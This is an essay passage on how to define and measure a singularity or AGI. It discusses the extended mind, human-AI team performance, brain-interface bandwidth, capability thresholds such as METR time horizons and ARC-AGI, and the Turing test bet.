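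### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers shows how to argue for an explosion without assuming that intelligence is a single thing. Many psychologists believe that a general ability underlies people's scores on different tests, but Chalmers notes that others deny this, and that abilities which go together in humans may not do so in machines. He therefore uses a weaker set of assumptions. First, some capacity G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems with G. Second, people can create a system with more G than they have. Third, large enough increases in G always raise some capacity H that people care about. G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If these assumptions hold and nothing stops the systems from using their abilities, both capacities explode.

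The argument needs only an ordinal scale for H, because a high enough G takes H past any given level, but it needs a ratio scale for G. If each generation has 1.1 times as much G as the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations and a millionfold increase takes 145. Chalmers's example of diminishing returns is a gain of 10 per cent followed by gains of 5 and 2.5 per cent. If the gains kept halving for ever, they would compound to only about 21 per cent. He concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as its logarithm.

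This defends the idea of an explosion but gives little support to the intelligence-expansion definition, because Chalmers's argument is about whichever systems come at the end of the chain, and those may not include people. He does consider enhanced brains, and he counts a person with a computing implant as partly artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent one would qualify as greater-than-human AI. But he suspects that any enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best a first stage, because the core would limit speed and perhaps much else.

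### Output per hour

A more ordinary measure is how much work a person finishes in an hour, with and without AI. This is on a ratio scale, but each ratio applies only to its own task. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour, a ratio of 1.15. The research group METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer over their tasks with the AI tools of early 2025, a ratio of about 0.84. To combine these ratios into one figure, someone would have to decide how many support calls are worth one software fix.

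The measure also gives odd results when AI does most of the work, because output per human hour grows without limit as human hours approach zero. Suppose a job that used to take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, now takes the seven seconds needed to type a request. Output per hour has risen about a millionfold, but the person typing may be no more intelligent than before.

### Where a person's mind stops

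Whether that person has become more intelligent depends on what counts as part of them. In the 1990s, Chalmers and another philosopher, Andy Clark, argued in *The Extended Mind* that minds can include things outside the skull. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 on the screen, including the time to select the button, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. If a neural implant did the same rotation, people would call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers see location as the only difference between the implant and the button, and excluding the button because it is outside the skull would assume the point in dispute.

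Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. They count the notebook's entries as beliefs because Otto rarely acts without the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this.

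A slow connection does not rule out the notebook as part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose biological memory has an unusually narrow link to the rest of her brain. She takes longer to recall the address, but she plainly believes it. This matters for Kurzweil because if Lucy's slow memory is part of her mind, a fast brain link cannot be what makes a device part of someone's mind.

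By these standards, a phone's address book is probably part of its owner's memory. An answer that an AI system has just composed probably isn't part of the user's beliefs, since careful users check it and nobody has accepted it before. The system might still be part of the user's thinking, as the Tetris button is. Clark has since applied the idea to chatbots in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), which describes building hybrid thinking systems as basic human nature.

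The best-known critics, Adams and Aizawa, open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The joke illustrates what they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to treat something as part of a thinking process because it is connected to that process. Nerves make muscles contract without being part of them, and a notebook can likewise affect Otto's thinking without being part of it. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", some property that makes a process thinking. They propose that thought involves content that does not get its meaning from convention. Ink in a notebook refers to a street only because people have agreed on what the words mean, whereas a brain state needs no such agreement.

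Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that these objections do not undermine the case for the extended mind. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Some of their evidence is also out of date. To show that brains process information differently from consumer electronics, they pointed out that brains can handle language and recognise faces while the devices cannot, but phones now do both. This removes a simple way to tell brains and devices apart, though it does not refute the argument about content, since a phone could handle language well and still have only borrowed meanings.

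If Clark and Chalmers are right, human intelligence began expanding with writing or earlier, and the singularity can only be a matter of degree. Their critics would not count phones and chatbots, so Kurzweil's expansion would require his direct link to the brain, and even that may not be enough. Adams and Aizawa argue that being connected to a mind does not make something part of it, and a cable into the neocortex is still a connection. On their view, the cloud would become part of the mind only if the processes running there were of the right kind.

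### What the person adds

No experiment can settle that dispute, but an experiment can show what the person contributes if it tests people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI beat about 70 per cent of those without it.

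Only 171 of the comparisons also included AI working alone. In these, people and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people or AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the same team's 2024 review. People alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The combination was therefore 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

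The 2024 review covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different experiments, but its results were similar, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two partners. The loss was larger in 2026, but the difference is within the margin of error. The pattern therefore doesn't seem specific to one generation of systems. However, results varied so much between experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues warn against applying the average to any particular use. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* cites a study of 140 radiologists in which AI help made some of them better at reading chest X-rays and others worse.

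How people and AI work together seems to affect how well they perform. Combinations did better when the two handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. When people received both an explanation of the AI's advice and feedback on whether it was right, the combination tended to outperform either one alone. When they received explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. These are correlations across different experiments, so they suggest ways to improve the combination but don't prove that those changes would work.

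A person who takes advice from a machine is also a poor model of the merged mind that Kurzweil describes, so he could reasonably say that the experiments test something else. They do show that combining a person with a more capable system doesn't automatically produce something better than the system alone. Even the gain over people alone is measured in standard deviations, which are not multiples, so it can't count towards a factor of a million.

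People's own abilities may also shrink as they use AI. *The extended hollowed mind* accepts that it is often sensible to let a machine carry out routine procedures and retrieve facts. But it warns that language models can also take over the work of weighing and combining ideas, and that people who skip this effort never learn to reason deeply themselves. For Clark and Chalmers, this might be no more a loss than Otto's reliance on his notebook, as long as the AI is always available. Their critics would have to say that such a person had become less intelligent.

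### How fast a brain link could be

A brain implant might raise the human contribution by bypassing slow fingers and speech. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, questions how far this could go, starting from a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimated how much information people use when they type, move, perceive and remember, counting only information that changes the outcome of the task. The estimates were usually around 10 bits per second, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because context makes most letters in English easy to guess. At 10 bits per second, a person gets through about 72 kilobytes in a 16-hour waking day.

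Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, replied in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second, because the estimate leaves out the constant unconscious work of controlling the body. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zheng and Meister counted only decisions. In Jiang's example, someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn, while muscles, touch and the spinal cord manage a far more complicated movement. Decisions seem the right thing to count when asking how fast a person could direct a vast external computer.

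Implants in people have so far stayed close to this range. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second. In 2025 its competitor Paradromics reported more than 200 bits per second, but in sheep. The company played tones to the animals and worked out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. That is a good test of the hardware, but the sheep were not trying to communicate anything. Jiang distinguishes between the signals an interface can record, the brain states software can tell apart, and what a person chooses and confirms. The sheep experiment measured the second of these. More electrodes will probably keep raising that figure, but Jiang expects the rate at which people form and approve intentions to rise much more slowly.

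These estimates are a problem for the idea that faster connections will make people proportionately more capable, but they don't show that human intelligence cannot expand. They all come from behaviour through a natural body, and Jiang leaves open whether a faster stream of plans exists inside the brain. Kurzweil's extra layers of neocortex are supposed to add to thought itself, which a count of outgoing decisions might miss.

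Jiang also notes that mammalian brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while their rhythms stayed much the same, and takes this as a sign that the body's pace constrains the brain's. The same fact gives Kurzweil some support, because intelligence grew enormously from small-brained mammals to humans without much change in the brain's speed. But evolution never attached a large machine to a brain that had developed without it. Jiang doubts that stimulation could install even a physical skill, because one pianist's brain activity would not fit another's hands, muscles and training.

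### A version that someone could test

The intelligence-expansion definition is most defensible when it specifies a multiple of performance rather than of intelligence. It might require that, by a stated date, a random sample of adults using technology that they carry or have implanted can complete most of a fixed list of varied tasks at least ten times as fast as they can without it, with no loss of quality. They would also have to do better on those tasks than the technology's AI does without them.

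The threshold of ten is a choice, as Kurzweil's billion was, and someone who expects a more dramatic change can pick a larger number. The sample is random so that the result doesn't depend on one person with an excellent implant. Each task has its own ratio, and success is required on most of the tasks, so the testers don't have to decide how many support calls equal one software fix. People who reject the extended mind can restrict the technology to implants if they say so beforehand. The testers should also record how well people do without the technology, since a ratio can rise because unaided performance has fallen.

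The comparison with AI alone makes the test demanding, because without it a person who typed one request and received a year's work would pass easily. Better AI makes the tenfold gain easier to reach but the human contribution harder to show. To predict a merger on these terms is to predict that the shortfall of 0.35 standard deviations against the better partner working alone will become a gain and remain one as the AI improves.

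## Writing a capability threshold

A capability definition avoids the argument about where a person's mind ends, because only the machine has to change. Whoever writes one still has to decide which tasks count, which people the machine must match, how fast and cheaply it must work, how much help it may have, and how to combine results on many tasks into one verdict. The most carefully worked-out definitions of this kind are for AGI rather than a singularity, but a capability threshold for a singularity would need the same decisions at a higher level of ability.

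### Choosing the tasks

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this definition potentially very useful, since a system that met it would unquestionably matter. But "humans" could mean average workers or the best in each job, and "most" could be measured by number of tasks, hours worked or wages earned. The list of valuable work also changes, because tasks lose value when machines make them cheap, and people move to work that machines don't yet do.

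Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that the charter describes the state of the world instead of a property of the AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which no laboratory test of the system can determine.

Testing abilities instead of jobs avoids this problem. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern intelligence tests. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 per cent, and a total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.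 GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates this kind of definition highly for breadth. An existing theory fixes the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones that a system fails. But the theory describes people, and nobody has shown that the same ten categories are the right way to divide a machine's abilities.

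The ten tasks in Marcus's bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage are a more personal selection. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* mentions three of them: writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Others include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Brundage wins if a panel judges that AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

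Readers can understand such a list at once, but some of its tasks are much easier to check than others. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists, but judging a screenplay takes taste. Nobel committees often wait decades before rewarding a discovery, so the panel will have to guess what a committee would eventually decide.

### Choosing the people

Marcus also co-authored *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a much lower threshold than his bet does. It requires the ability of a well-educated adult, and almost no well-educated adult could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. The two thresholds are compatible because Marcus specified that the bet concerned AGI "as good or better than the best human", but a headline saying that AI had or had not reached "Marcus's definition of AGI" could be right about one and wrong about the other.

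Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the comparison explicit. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the scale, which runs from Level 0 (no AI) to Level 5 (outperforms all humans). Level 1 is comparable to an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. "Skilled" means people who have the relevant skill, so the scale compares a system's written English with that of people who can write English. A general system has to reach the percentile on most cognitive tasks, so it can fall short on some.

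In March 2026 Google DeepMind followed this with a new framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties, including several missing from the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). The comparison group is now a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues want private test questions and independent checks of the results, and they report a percentile for each faculty. The profiles they describe include a system above the median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten.

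Most people would not have the first of these profiles, even though it sounds like an average person. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share is larger. It would be one in 11 if scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5. By the same arithmetic, a system just above the median on every faculty would outperform only a small minority of people on all ten. Anyone who announces that AI has reached the "median human" therefore needs to say whether this means task by task or person by person.

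Nobody can yet apply the 2026 framework in full. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

### Speed, cost and help

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They still want testers to record it, since a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed one of their ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 points for it, mainly because it was slow with images and sound. A very slow system could therefore lose 10 points under the second scheme without losing any under the first.

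None of these wordings includes a limit on cost. Hendrycks and colleagues include affordability only in a separate category, "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks more effectively and more affordably than people. Cost matters a great deal for a singularity because Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to do more research than people would have done without them. If a machine researcher equalled the best human but cost ten times as much to run, a laboratory would usually do better to hire another human, and progress would hardly speed up until the price fell.

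A system can get help from tools or from people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that language models are at best mediocre at chess, but a model with internet access can download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and would give the people in the comparison group the same access to external tools. A person with the same engine would play just as well, so the model's advantage would largely disappear. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They switch off external tools such as search in some tests, and they call using search to cover for an unreliable memory a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a weakness.

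The amount of human help allowed is harder to specify. The charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous", and the hardest of the Marcus and Brundage tasks allow little or no human involvement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the psychometric definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. Readers could therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI if it answers every question well but never decides what to work on next.

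### Combining uneven scores

Suppose a system scores 95, 90, 90 and 20 on four abilities and the threshold is 70. Its average is 73.75, so it passes. If every ability has to reach 70, it fails badly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats these two rules as points on a continuous range. The general formula is

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

where the x's are the scores and p determines how far a strong ability can make up for a weak one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and the result approaches the minimum.

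| Rule | Value of p | Result | Passes 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 73.75 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | approaching 0 | 62.6 | No |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 48.3 | No |
| Minimum | approaching −∞ | 20 | No |

The choice makes a large difference for real systems. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing but nothing for storing long-term memories. Its average was 57 per cent, while its geometric mean and minimum were both zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use the average but warn that it can mislead, because a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

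The case for the minimum is strongest when a job needs several abilities in sequence. Suppose a project has four steps, each depending on a different ability, and treat the four invented scores as chances of success. The chance that the system completes all four steps is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 15 per cent. If a person takes over the weak step and always succeeds, the chance rises to 77 per cent. So the weak ability matters most when nobody can take over that step. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) applies the minimum twice. It scores a system on its worst set of tests within each family, such as reasoning or memory, and then requires the system to pass a threshold in every family.

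But a strict minimum gives strange results for people. A blind mathematician would fail a test that included vision, and nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. The result also depends on how many abilities the testers list, because adding another can lower the minimum but never raise it.

Measurement error is also a problem for the minimum. Suppose a system's true score is 75 on all ten abilities, and each test has an independent standard error of 5 points. The system will reach 70 on any one test about 84 per cent of the time, but on all ten only 18 per cent of the time. Its average will reach 70 more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Testers who use the minimum therefore need much more precise tests, or a rule that counts a score as a failure only when it is clearly below the threshold.

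The average has a weakness too, because somebody has to choose the weights. In the invented example each ability counts for 25 per cent, but the system would fail if the weak ability counted for a little over 30 per cent and the others shared the rest equally. An average also assumes that a ten-point gain in vision makes up for a ten-point loss in mathematics, which no psychological theory establishes.

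The bet between Marcus and Brundage uses a count, eight tasks out of ten. This requires no weights, and a system can fail two tasks completely and still pass, but a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. The best rule depends on what the threshold is for. An average, weighted by the amount of work that needs each ability, is a reasonable way to estimate how much work AI could take over alongside people. For recursive self-improvement with no human in the loop, a minimum makes more sense, but only over the abilities that AI research needs.

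### How wording moves a forecast

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median forecast gave that a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

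An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. One possible reason is that the researchers who got the occupation question had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering it, and may have pictured the obstacles more vividly. Slow adoption does not explain the gap, because both questions asked what would be feasible.

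The forecasts are now dated, since the researchers made them before AI agents could do much useful work. The median date for all tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey, so it moved by 13 years in one year, far less than it changed when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Collecting more forecasts does not remove the problem. Live Science cites a 2025 analysis of more than 8,000 predictions by AI experts, entrepreneurs and scientists, some of whom saw roughly a 50 per cent chance of human-level AGI within a few decades. A collection that large can average out individual errors, but that doesn't help if the forecasters had different events in mind.

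### A threshold in hours

Tests with a maximum score become useless once systems approach the maximum. METR uses a measure without a fixed top score, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR first has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

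P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives one half. For an agent with a ten-hour horizon and an 80 per cent success rate on two-hour tasks, the formula would give a 20 per cent chance of success on 50-hour tasks.

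The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success on individual tasks of that length can also differ from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

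Horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!). METR considered its measurements unreliable above that length.

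METR then added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

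The measure has no maximum score in principle, but in practice it is limited by the longest tasks in the set. To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, and the confidence interval for its 12-hour estimate ran from five to 66 hours. Measured human times are also scarce for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those and estimates for the rest.

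Several re-analyses have examined how much this matters. In March METR (2026) calculated that one change to its statistical assumptions could cut the horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, so the trend is more reliable than any single value on it. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

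Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of time are not always equal steps in difficulty. Tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 fell in this easier range. Hours form a ratio scale, as computations per second do, but a tenfold longer horizon does not mean a tenfold gain in ability.

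The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other agents and seldom punished mistakes, and that METR's human sample was small and biased. The November update partly addresses the complaint about automatic scoring, and its results support the critics. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

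Data from real work suggest the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of about three hours or less, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such figures that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overestimate what AI can do on real research. Part of the difference is probably that METR times professionals who start with no knowledge of a project, so a task that takes them a day might take an insider a few hours. But that would not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict.

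Someone could still write a capability threshold in hours, such as a 50 per cent horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 40 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the current pace, which would put the date in the summer of 2028. If today's horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would shift by only about four months. Starting from three hours, as OpenAI's figures suggest, would delay it by more than a year even if growth were just as fast. The forecast therefore depends less on METR's error bars than on which tasks the threshold covers and whether the doubling continues.

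### Whether a threshold marks a break

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a perfectly worded threshold would not mark an important event. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion had immediate effects and left no doubt that the project had succeeded. In their view, no level of AI ability stands out from those just below it, and a new ability changes the economy only after companies have built products around it, retrained staff and reorganised their work. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, they note, annual growth averaged below 3 per cent.

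Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Two equally capable systems can have very different effects if one may only give advice and the other may spend money and run experiments. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI should not change anyone's plans.

A threshold can be useful without marking a sudden change. Teenagers' judgement doesn't suddenly improve when they reach the legal voting age, but the age determines who may vote. A capability threshold could likewise settle a bet or trigger a safety rule. This is only a limited reason to define a singularity by a threshold, because people who speak of a singularity usually mean that something about the world changes when it arrives.

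The argument about slow diffusion hardly applies to AI research, because the companies that build the models are also the first to use them. A new ability can therefore affect the next model before hospitals or law firms adopt it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI.

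A smooth rise in ability could also have abrupt effects near full automation. If AI did 90 per cent of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times faster. At 99 per cent it would go a hundred times faster, and once the last 1 per cent was automated, human speed would no longer limit it.

How large they would be depends on what else takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor mention computing limits, costs, the slow collection of real-world data and researchers' tendency to focus on popular ideas. If experiments took up half of all research time and AI could not shorten them, automating everything else would only double the speed of research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement and that it might bring some discontinuities, so they want early warning systems for it. They add that definitions of AGI do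 not capture recursive self-improvement, since either could come without the other.

There is good reason to set a threshold for AI research separately from AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as a system that independently carries out the whole cycle of AI research and development and produces markedly more advanced systems without human input. Such a system would not need every ability their definition of AGI requires. It could score zero for hearing, for example, and still design its successor.

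## What happened when earlier thresholds were passed

People have been setting thresholds for machine intelligence since 1950, and AI has passed several of them. Each of those passes tests the capability definition, because someone chose the threshold in advance and expected passing it to be significant.

### The Turing test and a $20,000 bet

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a practical way to approach the question of whether machines can think. Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor is an unusually careful attempt to turn it into a criterion. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each of three judges interviews each of four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message for two hours. At least two judges must take the computer for a human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat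 that of at least two of the three people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029.

These rules still have gaps. They require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. The number matters because judges could only rank a perfect imitation at random, so it would fail the ranking condition fairly often by chance. The rules also define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even from outside the body. Read literally, that might exclude a judge who relies on a phone.

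*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a much easier version. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and rarely writes more than a few words. They chose it 36 per cent of the time without that persona, and chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

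Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that the Turing test is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". ELIZA's result and the questions people asked give his view some support, since 61 per cent of games included small talk and only 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. But some people judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude to be an AI, which reflects a mistaken idea of AI more than gullibility. The test is also harder to pass than it sounds, because the system has to seem more human than an actual human.

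Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence directly. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, which fits Kurzweil's point that a machine would have to hide much of its ability. A machine would find this pretence harder to keep up over two hours of questioning, particularly because the bet's rules let every candidate invent a life story that a judge can then probe for contradictions.

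*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected a long series of dubious claims that computers had passed the Turing test. He rejected an early one, for a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, even though it would have helped his side of the bet. The bet was still open in October 2025. By then, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning, in response to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. On a related question about a long, adversarial test with informed judges, their median date was May 2029, which implies not much better than an even chance by the same deadline. The forecasters therefore evidently thought the exact rules mattered.

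Passing the five-minute test changed little. Even GPT-5, a later model, fell far short of AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Is AI the next phase of evolution?*, Dawkins (2026) accuses commentators of a "hasty scramble to move the goalposts" now that machines can pass. He is writing about consciousness, a separate question, but people make the same complaint about intelligence. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* recalls Kurzweil making it in 1991, when he said that each area of AI stops counting as AI once engineers master it. The complaint is fair against anyone who once endorsed a short, casual test, but not against Kapor and Kurzweil, who published their rules in 2002.

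### ARC-AGI and the conditions of a test

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. People need about 30 seconds. AI systems scored below 20 per cent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation.

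ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, did not treat o3's high score as the arrival of AGI. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a genuine breakthrough but noted that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. Results on the second version of the test supported that caution. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the o3 OpenAI later released, a different system from the preview, scored 53 per cent on the first version and 3 per cent on the second. The test's designers generally dismiss scores below 5 per cent as noise.

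| Version | Launch | An early score | A high score | Time from launch to high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | About five years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | 15 months or less |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, adapted set-up) | About six months |

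The shrinking times probably reflect some acceleration, but companies now compete on these tests, which few did in 2019, and they may have trained on similar puzzles. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' own code for turning numbers into colours, although nothing in the prompt mentioned the code or the test. The Foundation thinks that leading models had seen so many puzzles of this kind, by accident or design, that they needed much less reasoning to solve new ones.

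The third version replaced static puzzles with small games. Players get no instructions and have to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who were also new to the game, so trial and error scores poorly. The best result listed in ARC Prize's *Results* was 7.78 per cent on 9 July and 30.16 per cent on 24 July.

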